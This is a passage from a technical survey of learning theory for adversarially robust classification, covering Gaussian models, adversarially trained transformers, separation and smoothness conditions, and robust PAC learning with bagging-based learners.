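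For N training examples in D dimensions, a ReLU network needs on the order of ND extra parameters for this kind of memorization, up to logarithmic factors. For CIFAR-10, ND is about 150 million, which is within the range of network sizes that Bartoldson and colleagues trained. Li and Li also prove that for some distributions with well-separated classes, a network needs exponentially many parameters in D to achieve low adversarial risk, so memorizing can take far fewer parameters than becoming robust.

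Although such a network exists, training may not find it. To analyze training, Li and Li use a much simpler data model, in which each input consists of several patches and exactly one carries information about the label. They prove that adversarial training of a two-layer convolutional network on these data passes through three stages and ends in robust memorization. Their network is nonlinear, but their data model is about as stylized as a mixture of two Gaussians.

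### Transformers trained on many Gaussian tasks

In *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (October 2026), Kumano keeps the Gaussian data but changes the learner to a transformer, the type of network behind current language models. A transformer can learn a new task from examples in its prompt while its parameters stay fixed, which is called in-context learning. Kumano asks whether adversarial training on many tasks makes a transformer robust on a new task when the prompt contains only unperturbed examples.

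Each task is a mixture of two Gaussian classes. All tasks share one mean μ and one covariance matrix Σ, but a random rotation turns each task's data in its own direction. The prompt contains N labelled examples and a query, which an adversary may move by up to a fixed ℓ₂ radius shorter than μ. Let r be the number of distinct variances among the directions in which the classes differ. The main theorem concerns a transformer with at least r layers that minimizes the adversarial training loss over T tasks, with a limit on the size of its parameters. On every task in the family, including new ones, its adversarial risk exceeds the lowest possible value by at most a constant times

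1/√T + 1/N

with high probability. The constant may depend on the dimension, and the theorem assumes that training finds a global minimum. For two-layer transformers with r ≤ 2, Kumano also proves that continuous-time gradient descent reaches an optimal solution when it trains only one of the parameter matrices.

Ordinary training does not achieve this. If r is at least 2, a gap remains even with unlimited tasks and unlimited examples in the prompt. Consider two features with means 1 and 2, variances 1 and 4, and a radius of 0.94. The most accurate classifier has weights (1, 0.5), with a standard risk of 7.9% and an adversarial risk of 25.2%. The most robust one has weights (1, 1), with risks of 9.0% and 22.8%. An ordinarily trained transformer learns to compute the first kind of classifier from its prompt, while an adversarially trained one learns to compute the second.

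The same example shows why there is a condition on depth. In Kumano's construction, each layer can multiply by the covariance matrix Σ once, so L layers can produce any linear combination of μ, Σμ, …, Σ^(L−1)μ. One layer gives only multiples of μ = (1, 2). Two layers can also use Σμ = (1, 8), and (7/6)μ − (1/6)Σμ = (1, 1).

The paper keeps both of the original simplifications. The data are Gaussian, and "linear" in the title means that the attention layers omit their usual non-linear step. For a fixed prompt, the transformer's output is then a linear function of the query, so the dual-norm formula applies. Kumano also reaches the old conclusions, proving that, under some conditions, robust prediction needs on the order of √d examples in the prompt where standard prediction needs one.

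Kumano also experimented with six-layer transformers that use ordinary attention, which the theorem does not cover. Kumano trained them on pairs of image classes and tested them on classes absent from training. On Caltech-256 images, adversarial training raised robust accuracy from 23.8% to 62.4% and lowered standard accuracy from 78.0% to 74.6%. On Tiny ImageNet, robust accuracy rose less, from 27.6% to 52.8%, and standard accuracy fell by about 10 percentage points.

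## Replacing the Gaussian with weaker conditions: separation, margin and smoothness

Gaussian universality extends the exact formulas only to data that behave like Gaussian data. Other researchers drop the Gaussian assumption and require only one or two properties, such as a gap between the classes. Their theorems cover many more distributions, but they usually give an order of magnitude instead of an exact risk, and some of the rates are very slow.

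### Linearly separated classes

Two Gaussian clouds always overlap, which might be why robust learning needs more data in the Gaussian model. *Sample Complexity of Robust Linear Classification on Separated Data* (Bhattacharjee, Jha and Chaudhuri, 2021) excludes this overlap by assuming that some linear classifier has zero adversarial risk. Let ρ be the largest ℓ₂ distance between two inputs, divided by the distance from the inputs to the best separating hyperplane. A support vector machine trained on n examples then has an expected standard risk of at most a constant times ρ²/n in any dimension.

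Robust learning can still depend on the dimension. For any ρ above 20 and any method that returns a linear classifier, Bhattacharjee and colleagues construct a separated distribution on which the expected adversarial risk is at least a constant times d/n. The bound covers ℓ₂ and ℓ∞ attacks, among others.

In this construction, the inputs lie on d parallel line segments. Negative examples fill one end of each segment and positive examples the other, with a gap between them. A classifier can cross the gaps anywhere without making standard errors, but only one hyperplane is robust, and to find it the learner must locate the edges of all d gaps. With d = 10,000 and n = 1,000,000 examples, each segment receives about 100, so the example nearest to an edge is typically about 1% of the segment's length away. Across all segments, this uncertainty leads to an adversarial risk on the order of d/n,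 or 1%. By comparison, ρ²/n is only 0.04% when ρ = 21.

This result does not follow from the Gaussian lower bounds. For Gaussian classes, the lower bound on the excess risk is roughly d/n times the lowest possible adversarial risk, so it approaches zero as the classes move apart. On the separated data, the lowest possible standard and adversarial risks are both zero, but robust learning still needs more examples than standard learning.

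The dependence on d can disappear if the classes are further apart than robustness requires. Suppose a hyperplane through the origin is at least a distance γ from every perturbed input, and no perturbed input is longer than R. Bhattacharjee and colleagues go through the training set once with an adversarial version of the perceptron, a classical learning rule. For each example with label y, they find the worst perturbed input z, and if the current weights w misclassify it, they add yz to w.

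Each correction increases the component of w along the robust direction by at least γ and increases ‖w‖₂² by at most R². After M corrections, Mγ ≤ ‖w‖₂ ≤ R√M, so M ≤ R²/γ². The learner therefore makes at most this many robust errors on n random examples, and the weights at a random step of the pass have an expected adversarial risk of at most R²/(γ²n). The bound becomes useless as γ approaches zero, the case the lower bound covers.

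The dimension does not appear in this bound, but under ℓ∞ attacks it can affect the bound through R. Suppose the first of a million features equals 2y and the others are always zero. Without an adversary, R²/γ² is 1. An ℓ∞ adversary with ε = 0.1 can raise an input's ℓ2 norm to about 100, and R²/γ² rises to about 2,800. Yet the weights yx from a single unperturbed example give a robust classifier, so the bound can be very loose.

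### Separation without linearity

*When are Non-Parametric Methods Robust?* (Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri, 2020) assumes only that the classes are more than 2ε apart, as they were for several image datasets in the measurements described earlier. The boundary between the classes may have any shape. On such data, the adversarial risk of the nearest-neighbour rule tends to zero as the sample grows, at least for attacks of radius slightly smaller than ε. The same holds for kernel classifiers, which take a vote weighted by distance, if the weights fall off quickly enough.

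Separation does not make every accurate method robust. Suppose positive examples are spread uniformly between 0 and ¼ and negative ones between ½ and 1, with both classes equally common. A histogram classifier repeatedly halves the intervals that contain many examples, then labels each interval by majority vote. The interval from ¼ to ½ never contains an example, so it keeps its default label. If that label is −1, an adversary with ε = 0.1 can push every positive example above 0.15 across the boundary. The adversarial risk is then 20% however large the sample, although the standard risk tends to zero. The nearest-neighbour rule puts its boundary near 0.375, too far from either class for the adversary to push examples across it.

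When the classes are closer together, the most accurate classifier can have an adversarial risk of 100%. This happens if the more likely label alternates over distances much shorter than ε, because the adversary can always reach a point that the classifier labels differently. Always predicting the same label gives a risk of 50% if the labels are balanced. Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri therefore analyse adversarial pruning, which removes as few training examples as possible so that the remaining classes are at least 2ε apart. Nearest neighbours on the pruned data approach the lowest possible adversarial risk for general distributions, but the theorem gives no convergence rate.

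With two classes, pruning can be done in time polynomial in the sample size. Every conflict is between a positive and a negative example, so pruning is the matching problem that Bhagoji and colleagues solved for 4,000 images. Dohmatob (2024), in *Consistent Adversarially Robust Linear Classification*, objects that pruning is computationally intractable, but this is not true for two classes.

### Linear classifiers with overlapping classes

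Dohmatob allows overlapping classes and noisy labels, but returns to linear classifiers and measures excess risk relative to the best of them. The main assumption, a small-ball condition, is that the probability of the score y⟨w,x⟩ falling in an interval tends to zero with the interval's length, uniformly over all weights with ‖w‖∗ = 1. This holds if the inputs of each class have a probability density.

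A robust error occurs when the score is at most ε. Counting these errors gives a function of w that jumps, which is hard to minimize, so the method minimizes a smoothed count:

(1/n) Σᵢ Q((yᵢ⟨w,xᵢ⟩ − ε)/h)

Here Q falls smoothly from 1 to 0, and h sets the width of the transition. If h shrinks quickly enough as n grows, the excess adversarial risk is at most of order

√(d log n / n)

with high probability, for all attack radii and any norm. In a two-feature Gaussian simulation, a fixed h = 1 failed to reach the lowest risk, while a shrinking h succeeded.

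The small-ball condition is needed only for the smoothing. If many scores were exactly ε, the smoothed loss would count each as a partial error however small h was. Without smoothing, the first step of the proof gives the same rate for RERM under every distribution. The condition lets one minimize a smooth function instead, but that function is still not convex, so the algorithm is guaranteed only to find a stationary point, although in Dohmatob's experiments it always found the global minimum.

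For two Gaussian classes with a fixed signal-to-noise ratio, the minimax rate for the excess risk is of order d/n. With 100 features and 10,000 examples, this rate gives 1%, ignoring constants and logarithms, while the slower rate √(d/n) gives 10% and would need a million examples to reach 1%. In the proof in *Sharp Statistical Guarantees for Adversarially Robust Gaussian Classification*, the estimated mean and covariance are wrong by about √(d/n), but the risk is flat around the best classifier, so the excess risk depends on the square of this error, which is about d/n.

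Without a parametric model, labels may be almost random in many separate regions. If 10,000 examples are spread over 100 regions, the observed share of positive labels in each has a standard error of about 5 percentage points, so the learner often picks the less common label where the true share is 52%. This is why √(d/n) is the best possible rate even without an adversary. Dohmatob's theorem still guarantees only this slower rate when the data are Gaussian.

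The experiments used 20 features and up to 10,000 examples. Adversarial risk approached the lowest possible value both for Gaussian data and for Gaussian data with all negative values set to zero. The second dataset violates the small-ball condition, since about half the values of a feature can be exactly zero. The violation probably did no harm because the smoothing matters only for scores near ε.

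### Log-concave inputs and computing time

With arbitrary label noise, even computing a nearly optimal linear classifier is hard. In *Robust learning of halfspaces under log-concave marginals*, Lange and Vasilyan (2025) avoid this difficulty by letting the algorithm return a non-linear classifier. They assume that the inputs have a log-concave density, meaning one whose logarithm is concave, such as a single Gaussian or a uniform distribution on a cube. The inputs must also have mean zero, unit variance in every direction and tails no heavier than a Gaussian's.

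Under these conditions, the probability that an input lies within ℓ₂ distance ε of a flat boundary is at most a constant times ε in any dimension. For standard normal inputs and a boundary through the origin, this probability is about 8% at ε = 0.1. Without such a condition, every input could lie within ε of the best boundary.

The fastest known methods for this problem fit a polynomial and predict its sign, but such a classifier can be very fragile. For example, the sign of x₁x₂⋯x₁₀₀ changes whenever one of the 100 features crosses zero. At ε = 0.01, an adversary can change the answer for at least 55% of standard normal inputs, compared with 0.8% for a linear classifier. Lange and Vasilyan restrict the regression to polynomials whose signs rarely change when random noise is added to the input. They then correct the classifier by flipping its answer wherever most random perturbations of the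 input would flip it.

For a target accuracy τ, the classifier's standard risk exceeds that of the best linear classifier by at most a constant times τ. The fraction of inputs whose predicted label changes somewhere within distance ε is at most a constant times (ε + τ). The algorithm needs about d^(1/τ²) examples and steps, up to logarithmic factors in the exponent. This matches the best known method without robustness, but for d = 100 and τ = 0.1 it means about 10²⁰⁰ examples and steps.

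An equal mixture of two Gaussians is log-concave only if each mean is at most one standard deviation from the midpoint. The well-separated classes of the 2018 model violate this condition, so log-concavity is not simply a weaker form of the Gaussian mixture assumption.

### Splitting the excess adversarial risk

In *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks*, Zhang and colleagues give a short proof of the two-sided bound described earlier, which holds for every classifier and every distribution. If S is the probability that the classifier's answer changes somewhere in B(x), and both excess risks are relative to the lowest possible standard risk, the bound is

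½(excess standard risk + S) ≤ excess adversarial risk ≤ excess standard risk + S

To prove this, fix an input x and let p be the probability of its more likely label. The best standard classifier errs at x with probability 1 − p. A classifier's excess standard risk at x, written e, is 0 if it chooses the more likely label and 2p − 1 otherwise.

- If the classifier gives one answer throughout B(x), the attack has no effect. The excess adversarial risk at x is e, and x adds nothing to S, so both inequalities hold.
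- If it gives both answers within B(x), the adversary can always cause an error. The excess adversarial risk is then 1 − (1 − p) = p, and x adds 1 to S. Since e ≤ 2p − 1, p is at least (e + 1)/2, and since p ≤ 1, it is at most e + 1.

Averaging over x gives the theorem. The proof assumes only that B(x) contains x, so the theorem holds for perturbation sets of any shape. The excess is half the sum when both labels are equally likely at every x, and the full sum when x determines the label and the classifier is accurate.

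### Rates for smooth label probabilities

To obtain a rate, Zhang and colleagues add conditions on η(x), the probability of a positive label at x:

- *Smoothness β:* for β ≤ 1, η changes by at most a constant times the distance moved, raised to the power β.
- *Margin α:* the probability that η(x) is within t of ½ is at most a constant times t^α.
- *Density:* the inputs fill the cube [0,1]^d, with a density bounded above and away from zero.

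For ℓ₂ attacks with β ≤ 1 and αβ < 1, the minimax excess adversarial risk is of order

n^(−β(1+α)/(2β+d)) + ε^(β(1+α)/(β+1))

The first term is the classical rate without an adversary. The second comes from the attack and remains even if the learner knows the distribution. With one feature, β = 1, α = ½, a million examples and ε = 0.0001, each term is 0.1%, ignoring constants, so more data could at best halve the total.

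The exponent of ε comes from a trade-off between standard risk and exposure to perturbation. Suppose η crosses ½ inside an interval of width 0.01 and differs from ½ by about 0.01 there. A classifier that ignores the crossing has an excess standard risk of about 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. A classifier that puts a boundary there exposes the inputs within ε of it, which are again a fraction of about 0.0001. The margin condition allows η to be this close to ½ on about a tenth of the inputs, enough for ten such intervals, so either choice contributes about 10 × 0.0001 = 0.1% in total.

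Without the smoothness condition, labels could alternate at distances shorter than any given ε, and the error added by the attack would not vanish as ε shrinks. Dropping the margin condition would allow α to be close to zero, which would raise the added error in the example from 0.1% to 1%.

According to Zhang and colleagues, Xing and colleagues found in 2021 that the attack term is only ε^(β(1+α)) when the adversary chooses perturbations without using the fitted classifier. In the example, this is 0.0001%, a thousandth of the worst-case value.

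If η is smoother in some features than in others, an average smoothness determines the first term, and the least smooth feature determines the second. The method that attains the rate fits a separate polynomial in each cell of a grid. When the attack term dominates, the cells must be wider than in ordinary classification, so that the classifier ignores small crossings. Under a slightly stricter condition, the learner can choose the cell size by measuring adversarial risk on held-out data, without knowing α or β.

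On a breast cancer dataset with 569 cases and three features, this method had an average test error of 6.4% over 17 attack radii. Adversarially trained neural networks had 6.8% and 7.0%, and nearest neighbours after adversarial pruning had 8.9%.

### The accuracy–robustness curve

Ignoring a small crossing improves robustness but adds standard errors. Zhang and colleagues limit the expected excess standard risk to a budget b and find the lowest adversarial risk that a learner can then guarantee. For β ≤ 1 and αβ < 1, the attack term becomes

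- ε^(αβ), if b is at most ε^(β(1+α))
- ε × b^(−(1−αβ)/(β(1+α))), for budgets between this value and ε^(β(1+α)/(β+1))
- ε^(β(1+α)/(β+1)), for larger budgets

With α = ½, β = 1, ε = 0.0001 and enough data to make the statistical term negligible, the curve passes through these values, again without constants:

| Allowed excess standard risk | Cost of the attack |
|---|---|
| 0.0001% | 1% |
| 0.003% | 0.3% |
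| 0.1% or more | 0.1% |

Giving up a tenth of a percentage point of standard accuracy thus reduces the accuracy lost to the attack by a factor of ten. This conflict between standard and robust accuracy is much milder than in the distribution of Tsipras and colleagues, because here both excess risks tend to zero as the radius shrinks and the amount of data grows.

With finite data, a method that learns at the best standard rate cannot always learn at the best adversarial rate. With one feature, the same α and β, and ε = 1/√n, the best adversarial rate is n^(−3/8), but a method that must also learn at the best standard rate achieves only n^(−1/3). These adversarial rates differ by a factor of n^(1/24), which is 1.8 for a million examples and reaches 10 only at n = 10²⁴. The theorem leaves out constants, which could easily matter more than this factor at any realistic sample size.

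### Neural networks and high dimension

Liu, Jiao and colleagues (2023), in *Non-Asymptotic Bounds for Adversarial Excess Risk under Misspecified Models*, study adversarially trained ReLU networks that can only approximate the best function. They limit how fast a network's output can change with its input. A looser limit allows a better approximation but requires a larger network, which is harder to learn. For ℓ∞ attacks and a target with smoothness β ≥ 1, the best balance gives an excess adversarial classification risk of at most order n^(−β/(2d+3β)) + ε, up to logarithmic factors.

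This bound requires η to stay at least a fixed distance from ½ everywhere. If η is continuous and the inputs form one connected region, the same label is then more likely everywhere, and a constant classifier is optimal. The problem is therefore nontrivial only if a gap separates the regions where different labels are more likely. Liu and colleagues also suggest that robustness can hurt accuracy, because their bound on the standard risk grows with ε, but they acknowledge that a complete analysis would also need lower bounds.

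Rates based on smoothness become extremely slow in high dimension. The table shows how many times more data it takes to halve the part of each bound that depends on n, ignoring logarithms.

| Condition | Rate in n | d = 14 | d = 784 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear separation by more than the attack requires | 1/n | 2 | 2 |
| Two Gaussian classes | 1/n | 2 | 2 |
| Small-ball condition, linear classifiers | 1/√n | 4 | 4 |
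| Smoothness β = 1, margin α = ½ | n^(−1.5/(d+2)) | 1,600 | 10¹⁵⁸ |
| Network approximation, β = 1 | n^(−1/(2d+3)) | 2 billion | 10⁴⁷³ |

The smoothness rates are slow because the learner has to estimate label probabilities separately in each small region. Halving the width of a region in 14 dimensions splits it into 16,384 smaller ones. Since MNIST images vary locally in only about 14 directions, a theorem for low-dimensional data might give a much better rate. The existing minimax theorem does not cover such data because it assumes that the inputs fill the whole cube.

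### Checking the conditions on real data

Linear separation is the easiest condition to test, since we can check whether any linear classifier is robustly correct on a whole sample by solving a convex optimization problem. If no such classifier exists, the distribution is not separable. Finding one is weak evidence of separation when the number of examples is not much larger than the dimension, because even overlapping Gaussian classes then usually look separated.

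One can also plot a trained classifier's scores to see whether they cluster near ε, but this tests only one weight vector, and the small-ball condition applies to all of them. MNIST violates the condition as stated, because the corner pixels are black in every image and a classifier that uses only those pixels always has a score of zero. Removing constant pixels does not fully fix this, since many others are black in most images. Log-concavity requires every one-dimensional projection of the data to have a single peak, so one projection with two clear peaks is enough to rule it out.

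Smoothness and margin are much harder to check. Each photograph usually appears once with one label, which gives little information about the probability of that label. Having many people label each image would give estimates of η at those images, and so a rough idea of the margin exponent. However many images were labeled this way, though, η could still oscillate between them at distances shorter than ε.

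## Learning robustly under every distribution, from the 2019 counterexample to the 2026 bounds

The PAC framework avoids conditions such as smoothness by restricting the class of classifiers instead of the data. In robust PAC learning, the learner knows a class H and the perturbation sets B(x), and receives n independent examples from an unknown distribution. H is robustly learnable if, for every target error τ and failure probability δ, some finite n guarantees

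adversarial risk ≤ lowest adversarial risk in H + τ

with probability at least 1 − δ. The same n must work for every distribution.

The realizable setting includes only distributions for which some classifier in H has zero adversarial risk. The agnostic setting includes all distributions and requires more data. If a perfect classifier exists, a single error is enough to reject a classifier, and one with a risk of 1% will usually make an error within a few hundred examples. In the agnostic setting, the learner may have to distinguish a risk of 10% from 11%, which takes thousands of examples. Sample sizes therefore grow like 1/τ in the realizable setting and 1/τ² in the agnostic one.

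A proper learner, such as RERM, must return a member of H, while an improper learner may return any function. For example, the majority vote of three linear classifiers usually has a bent boundary, so a learner that returns such a vote is improper for linear classifiers.

### VC dimension

The VC dimension V of a class is the largest number of points that its members can label in every possible way. Classifiers on a line that label points +1 to the right of some threshold and −1 to the left have V = 1, because they can give a single point either label but cannot label the left of two points +1 and the right one −1. Linear classifiers in the plane can label the corners of a triangle in all eight ways, but no set of four points in all sixteen, so V = 3. With d input features and a constant term, linear classifiers have V = d + 1, or 785 for MNIST-sized images.

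A class with finite V can produce only a small fraction of the possible labellings of a large sample. By the Sauer–Shelah lemma, it can label n ≥ V points in at most (en/V)^V ways. For V = 3 and n = 100, that is at most about 744,000 of the roughly 10³⁰ possible labellings.

Without an adversary, a class is learnable exactly when V is finite, and a learner can learn it by choosing the classifier with the fewest training errors. The best possible sample size is of order V/τ in the realizable setting and V/τ² in the agnostic one. For V = 785 and τ = 1%, these are 78,500 and 7.85 million examples, ignoring constants and the dependence on δ.

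### Linear classifiers under norm-bounded attack

Cullina, Bhagoji and Mittal (2018), in *PAC-learning in the presence of evasion adversaries*, extended this theory to attacked inputs. They gave each classifier a third output, "always wrong", at every x where the adversary can obtain both answers within B(x). Learning the original class against the adversary is then equivalent to learning these modified functions without an adversary. The adversarial VC dimension is the largest number of labelled examples on which the class can produce every pattern of robust errors. If it is finite, RERM learns the class robustly from a number of examples proportional to this dimension, up to a logarithmic factor.

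For linear classifiers and attacks of bounded ℓp norm, the adversarial VC dimension is d + 1, the same as the ordinary one. The dual-norm formula gives a short proof that it is no larger. For any d + 2 labelled examples, let sᵢ = yᵢ(⟨w,xᵢ⟩ + b) be a classifier's score on example i. The classifier makes a robust error on that example when sᵢ ≤ ε‖w‖∗. The d + 2 scores depend linearly on the d + 1 parameters in w and b, so some fixed numbers aᵢ, not all zero, satisfy Σ aᵢsᵢ = 0 for every classifier. We can assume Σ aᵢ ≥ 0, since reversing the sign of every aᵢ preserves this equation.

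Now suppose some classifier is robustly correct on exactly the examples with aᵢ > 0. Then aᵢsᵢ is at least aᵢε‖w‖∗ for every i, and strictly larger when aᵢ > 0. Summing over i gives Σ aᵢsᵢ > ε‖w‖∗ Σ aᵢ ≥ 0, which contradicts Σ aᵢsᵢ = 0. Therefore, at least one pattern of robust errors is impossible on any d + 2 examples.

This answers the question about half-spaces that Schmidt and colleagues left open. An adversary can even lower the dimension to d if it can set one pixel to any value, because a robust linear classifier then has to ignore that pixel.

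For other classes, Cullina and colleagues showed that the adversarial VC dimension can be arbitrarily smaller or larger than V. Attias, Kontorovich and Mansour showed that it is at most of order V log k if each perturbation set has at most k members, a result Montasser (2023) proves in *Theoretical Foundations of Adversarially Robust Learning*. This bound is weak for images. With 784 pixels of 256 brightness levels each, an ℓ∞ radius of 0.1 allows up to 51 values per pixel, so log₂k is about 4,400. When perturbation sets are infinite, V does not bound the adversarial VC dimension.

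### A class that no proper learner can learn

In *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly*, Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2019) constructed a class with V = 1 on which every proper learner fails, even in the realizable setting and however large the sample. These learners include RERM, the idealized form of adversarial training.

A small version of the construction uses six inputs, all labeled +1, whose perturbation sets B(x) do not overlap. The class contains one classifier for each of the 15 pairs of inputs. For example, the classifier for x₁ and x₄ outputs −1 at one chosen point in B(x₁) and one in B(x₄), and +1 everywhere else. No two classifiers output −1 at the same point, and none outputs −1 at any of the six inputs themselves. Every classifier is therefore correct on all six unperturbed inputs, but robust only at the four outside its pair.

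The VC dimension of this class is 1. Labeling two points in all four ways would require one classifier that outputs −1 at both and another that outputs −1 at the first and +1 at the second. But at most one classifier in the class outputs −1 at any point.

Now let the distribution be uniform over four of the six inputs, chosen at random and unknown to the learner. The classifier that is fragile at the other two inputs has zero adversarial risk. Suppose the learner sees two different inputs. Only two of the four unseen inputs belong to the distribution, and the learner can't tell which. Whatever classifier it returns is fragile at two inputs. At best, both are unseen, and each then belongs to the distribution with probability one half. On average, at least one of the four possible test inputs is therefore vulnerable, so the expected adversarial risk is at least 25%. This bound also applies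 to RERM, even though it makes no robust errors on its training data.

The same argument works with 3m inputs, a distribution supported on 2m of them, and classifiers that are each fragile at m inputs. For any proper learner that sees m examples, there is then a distribution on which its adversarial risk exceeds ⅛ with probability at least 1/7. To extend this result to every sample size with a single class, Montasser and colleagues combine infinitely many such blocks, one for each m = 1, 2, 3, …. They make each block's classifiers wrong on the unperturbed inputs of all the other blocks, so a learner gains nothing by choosing a classifier from another block. The combined class still has VC dimension 1.

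An improper learner can easily solve the problem within a block by taking the majority vote of any three different classifiers. At most one of them outputs −1 at any point, so the vote, which is not in the class, outputs +1 everywhere and is perfectly robust.

### When proper learning works

The perturbation sets in the counterexample can be ordinary balls, even on a line, but its classifiers are unusual because their predictions change only at isolated points. Ashtiani, Pathak and Urner (2020), in *Black-box Certification and Learning under Adversarial Perturbations*, exclude such cases by requiring both the classifiers and their margin areas to have finite VC dimension. A classifier's margin area is the set of inputs for which an allowed perturbation can change the prediction. Under this condition, RERM is enough, and in the agnostic setting it needs on the order of D log D/τ² examples,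 where D is the sum of the two VC dimensions.

The margin area of a linear classifier is a slab around its boundary, and slabs have finite VC dimension. Ashtiani and colleagues believe that most natural classes and perturbation sets meet the condition. Montasser and colleagues left open whether any particular neural network architecture requires an improper learner. The counterexample therefore rules out a general guarantee for adversarial training but does not explain the robust generalization gap of any actual network.

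Unlabelled data can help a proper learner here too. In the realizable setting, about V/τ labelled examples are enough to exclude every classifier with a standard risk above τ. Unlabelled inputs then exclude classifiers whose margin areas contain too many inputs, and the number needed depends on the VC dimension of the margin areas. In the agnostic setting, even knowing each classifier's standard risk and margin-area probability exactly may not identify the best one, because errors and margin areas can overlap. Ashtiani and colleagues describe two classifiers that each have a standard risk of ⅓ and a margin area of probability ⅓, but whose adversarial risks are ⅓ and ½.

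### The improper learner of 2019

Montasser and colleagues also proved a positive result. Every class of finite VC dimension is robustly learnable for every choice of perturbation sets, if the learner may be improper. In the realizable setting, their method works as follows:

1. Run RERM on every subset of the training data of a certain size, which is proportional to V.
2. Replace each training example with all its perturbations, and treat two perturbations with the same label as one if all the classifiers from the first step agree on both. This leaves a finite list of points.
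3. Apply boosting, which repeatedly picks a classifier that does well on the points that earlier picks got wrong, until at least 5/9 of the picks are right at every point on the list.
4. Keep a small selection of the picks that still has a correct majority at every point, and return its majority vote.

The vote makes no robust errors on the training data. It also generalizes, because it depends on only a few of the training examples and the others serve as a test set. The number of examples it depends on is determined in part by the dual VC dimension V*, which is the VC dimension V with the roles of inputs and classifiers exchanged. V* is the largest number of classifiers for which every pattern of answers occurs at some input. In the plane, two crossing lines create four regions, one for each pattern of two answers. Three lines create at most seven regions, and eight are needed, so linear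 classifiers in the plane have V* = 2. Their VC dimension V is 3.

The last step selects on the order of V* classifiers, each of which depends on about V examples, so the sample size is of order V·V*/τ, up to logarithms. For linear classifiers V* is close to V, but for some classes it reaches 2^(V+1) − 1. With V = 10, the bound could be about 2,000 times the ordinary one. The method also needs on the order of n^V runs of RERM, or 10³⁰ for V = 10 and n = 1,000. Montasser and colleagues asked whether the exponential dependence on V could be made linear, and suggested bagging as one improper method to consider.

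### Bagging robust minimizers

Bagging did turn out to be enough. It is a standard method, introduced by Leo Breiman in 1996, that trains on many random resamples of the data and takes a majority vote. In August 2026, Montasser (2026) proved in *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity* that the vote of about V* + log(1/δ) robust minimizers has an adversarial risk of at most order

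(V + log(1/δ))/n

in the realizable setting. To train each member of the vote, the algorithm picks a random number t between n/4 and n − 1, draws t examples with replacement from the first t training examples, and runs RERM on them.

Voting helps because a perturbation must fool at least half of the voting classifiers, whereas an adversary facing a single trained classifier can tailor the perturbation to it. In the counterexample, every voting classifier is vulnerable to some perturbations, but these differ between classifiers.

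The proof fixes one perturbation φ(x) for each input x before drawing the sample. The errors that classifiers make at these fixed points form a class of VC dimension at most V, so ordinary learning theory applies. It implies that the squared share of robust minimizers that are wrong at φ(x), averaged over x, is at most a constant times V/n. This bound holds for every φ, including the one that picks the perturbation where the most minimizers are wrong for each x. An input where at least half of the minimizers are wrong at some perturbation then contributes at least ¼ to the average, so such inputs must be rare.

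Montasser's bound also improves on results for easier versions of the problem. One version compares the learner with the best classifier under a slightly larger attack than the learner faces. The best earlier bound for metric balls still grew with the input dimension and as the difference between the two attacks shrank, while the new bound depends on neither.

### Matching ordinary learning

A month later, Hanneke and Shaeiri published the optimal order for both settings, which they had found independently. If R is the lowest adversarial risk in H, their improper learner has, with probability at least 1 − δ, an adversarial risk of at most

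R + C( √(R(V + log(1/δ))/n) + (V + log(1/δ))/n )

where C is a constant that does not depend on the class, the distribution or the perturbation sets. In the realizable setting R is zero, and the learner needs on the order of (V + log(1/δ))/τ examples. In the agnostic setting it needs at most order (V + log(1/δ))/τ².

No learner can improve on these orders for every perturbation set, because when the set contains only x itself, robust learning is ordinary learning, for which matching lower bounds are known. The bound gives a faster rate when R is small. With V = 785, a million examples and R = 1%, it bounds the excess risk at about 0.4 percentage points, ignoring C and δ, compared with 2.8 points under the simpler rate √(V/n).

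The table compares the three general results. It leaves out constants, logarithms in the sample sizes, and the dependence on δ.

| Learner | Realizable samples | Agnostic samples | Runs of RERM, realizable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montasser and colleagues, boosting | V·V*/τ | V·V*/τ² | n^V |
| Montasser, bagging | V/τ | V/τ² | V* |
| Hanneke and Shaeiri, bagging over subsets | V/τ | V/τ² | n(V* + log n), by sampling subsets |

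Only Hanneke and Shaeiri remove the logarithms in the agnostic setting. Montasser's agnostic bound has an extra factor of about log²n in the sample size.

### The leave-one-out proof

Hanneke and Shaeiri's basic method, binomial bagging, runs RERM on every subset of the training set and takes the majority vote of the resulting classifiers. The central lemma applies to n examples on which some member of H makes no robust errors. It states that if each example is left out in turn and the vote is trained on the other n − 1, the vote makes a robust error on the left-out example in at most 60V of the n cases.

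Call an example hard if it produces an error, and let q be the number of hard examples. For each hard example i, fix one perturbed input zᵢ in B(xᵢ) at which the vote trained without i is wrong. For a subset A of the n examples, let h_A be the classifier that RERM returns on A.

1. *Many subsets give wrong answers.* Half of all 2ⁿ subsets leave out a given hard example i. Their majority is wrong at zᵢ, so at least half of their classifiers are wrong there, which is at least a quarter of all subsets. On average over all subsets, h_A is therefore wrong at q/4 or more of the points zᵢ.
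2. *Some subsets give many wrong answers at once.* No classifier can be wrong at more than q of these points. If fewer than 1/16 of the subsets had at least q/5 wrong answers, the average would be below q/16 + (15/16)(q/5) = q/4. So at least 2ⁿ/16 subsets have q/5 or more wrong answers.
3. *Many of these subsets share a pattern.* By the Sauer–Shelah lemma, classifiers from H can produce at most M = (eq/V)^V patterns of right and wrong answers on the q fixed points, if q is at least V. At least 2ⁿ/(16M) subsets must therefore produce the same pattern, with at least q/5 wrong answers.
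4. *A shared pattern forces the same omissions.* If h_A is wrong at zᵢ, then A cannot contain example i, because RERM makes no robust errors on the examples it trains on. All subsets with the shared pattern therefore leave out the same q/5 or more examples. At most 2^(n − q/5) subsets do so.

Comparing the last two counts gives

2^(q/5) ≤ 16(eq/V)^V

The left side grows exponentially in q and the right side only polynomially, so the inequality fails for large q. For V = 1 and q = 60, the left side is 4,096 and the right side is about 2,610. In general, the inequality fails whenever q is at least 60V.

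The count doesn't depend on the size or shape of the perturbation sets because it uses only one fixed point from each. The vote allows these points to stay fixed. With a single robust minimizer, the adversary could choose a different zᵢ for every h_A, and V would no longer limit the number of patterns.

Because the examples are independent draws, any one of n + 1 examples is equally likely to be the test example. The lemma therefore bounds the expected adversarial risk of a vote trained on n examples by 60V/(n + 1). For a high-probability guarantee, the learner trains a separate vote on the first t examples for each t from n/4 to n − 1 and takes the majority of these votes. The final majority is wrong at a point only if at least half of the votes are wrong there, so its adversarial risk is at most twice the average of theirs.

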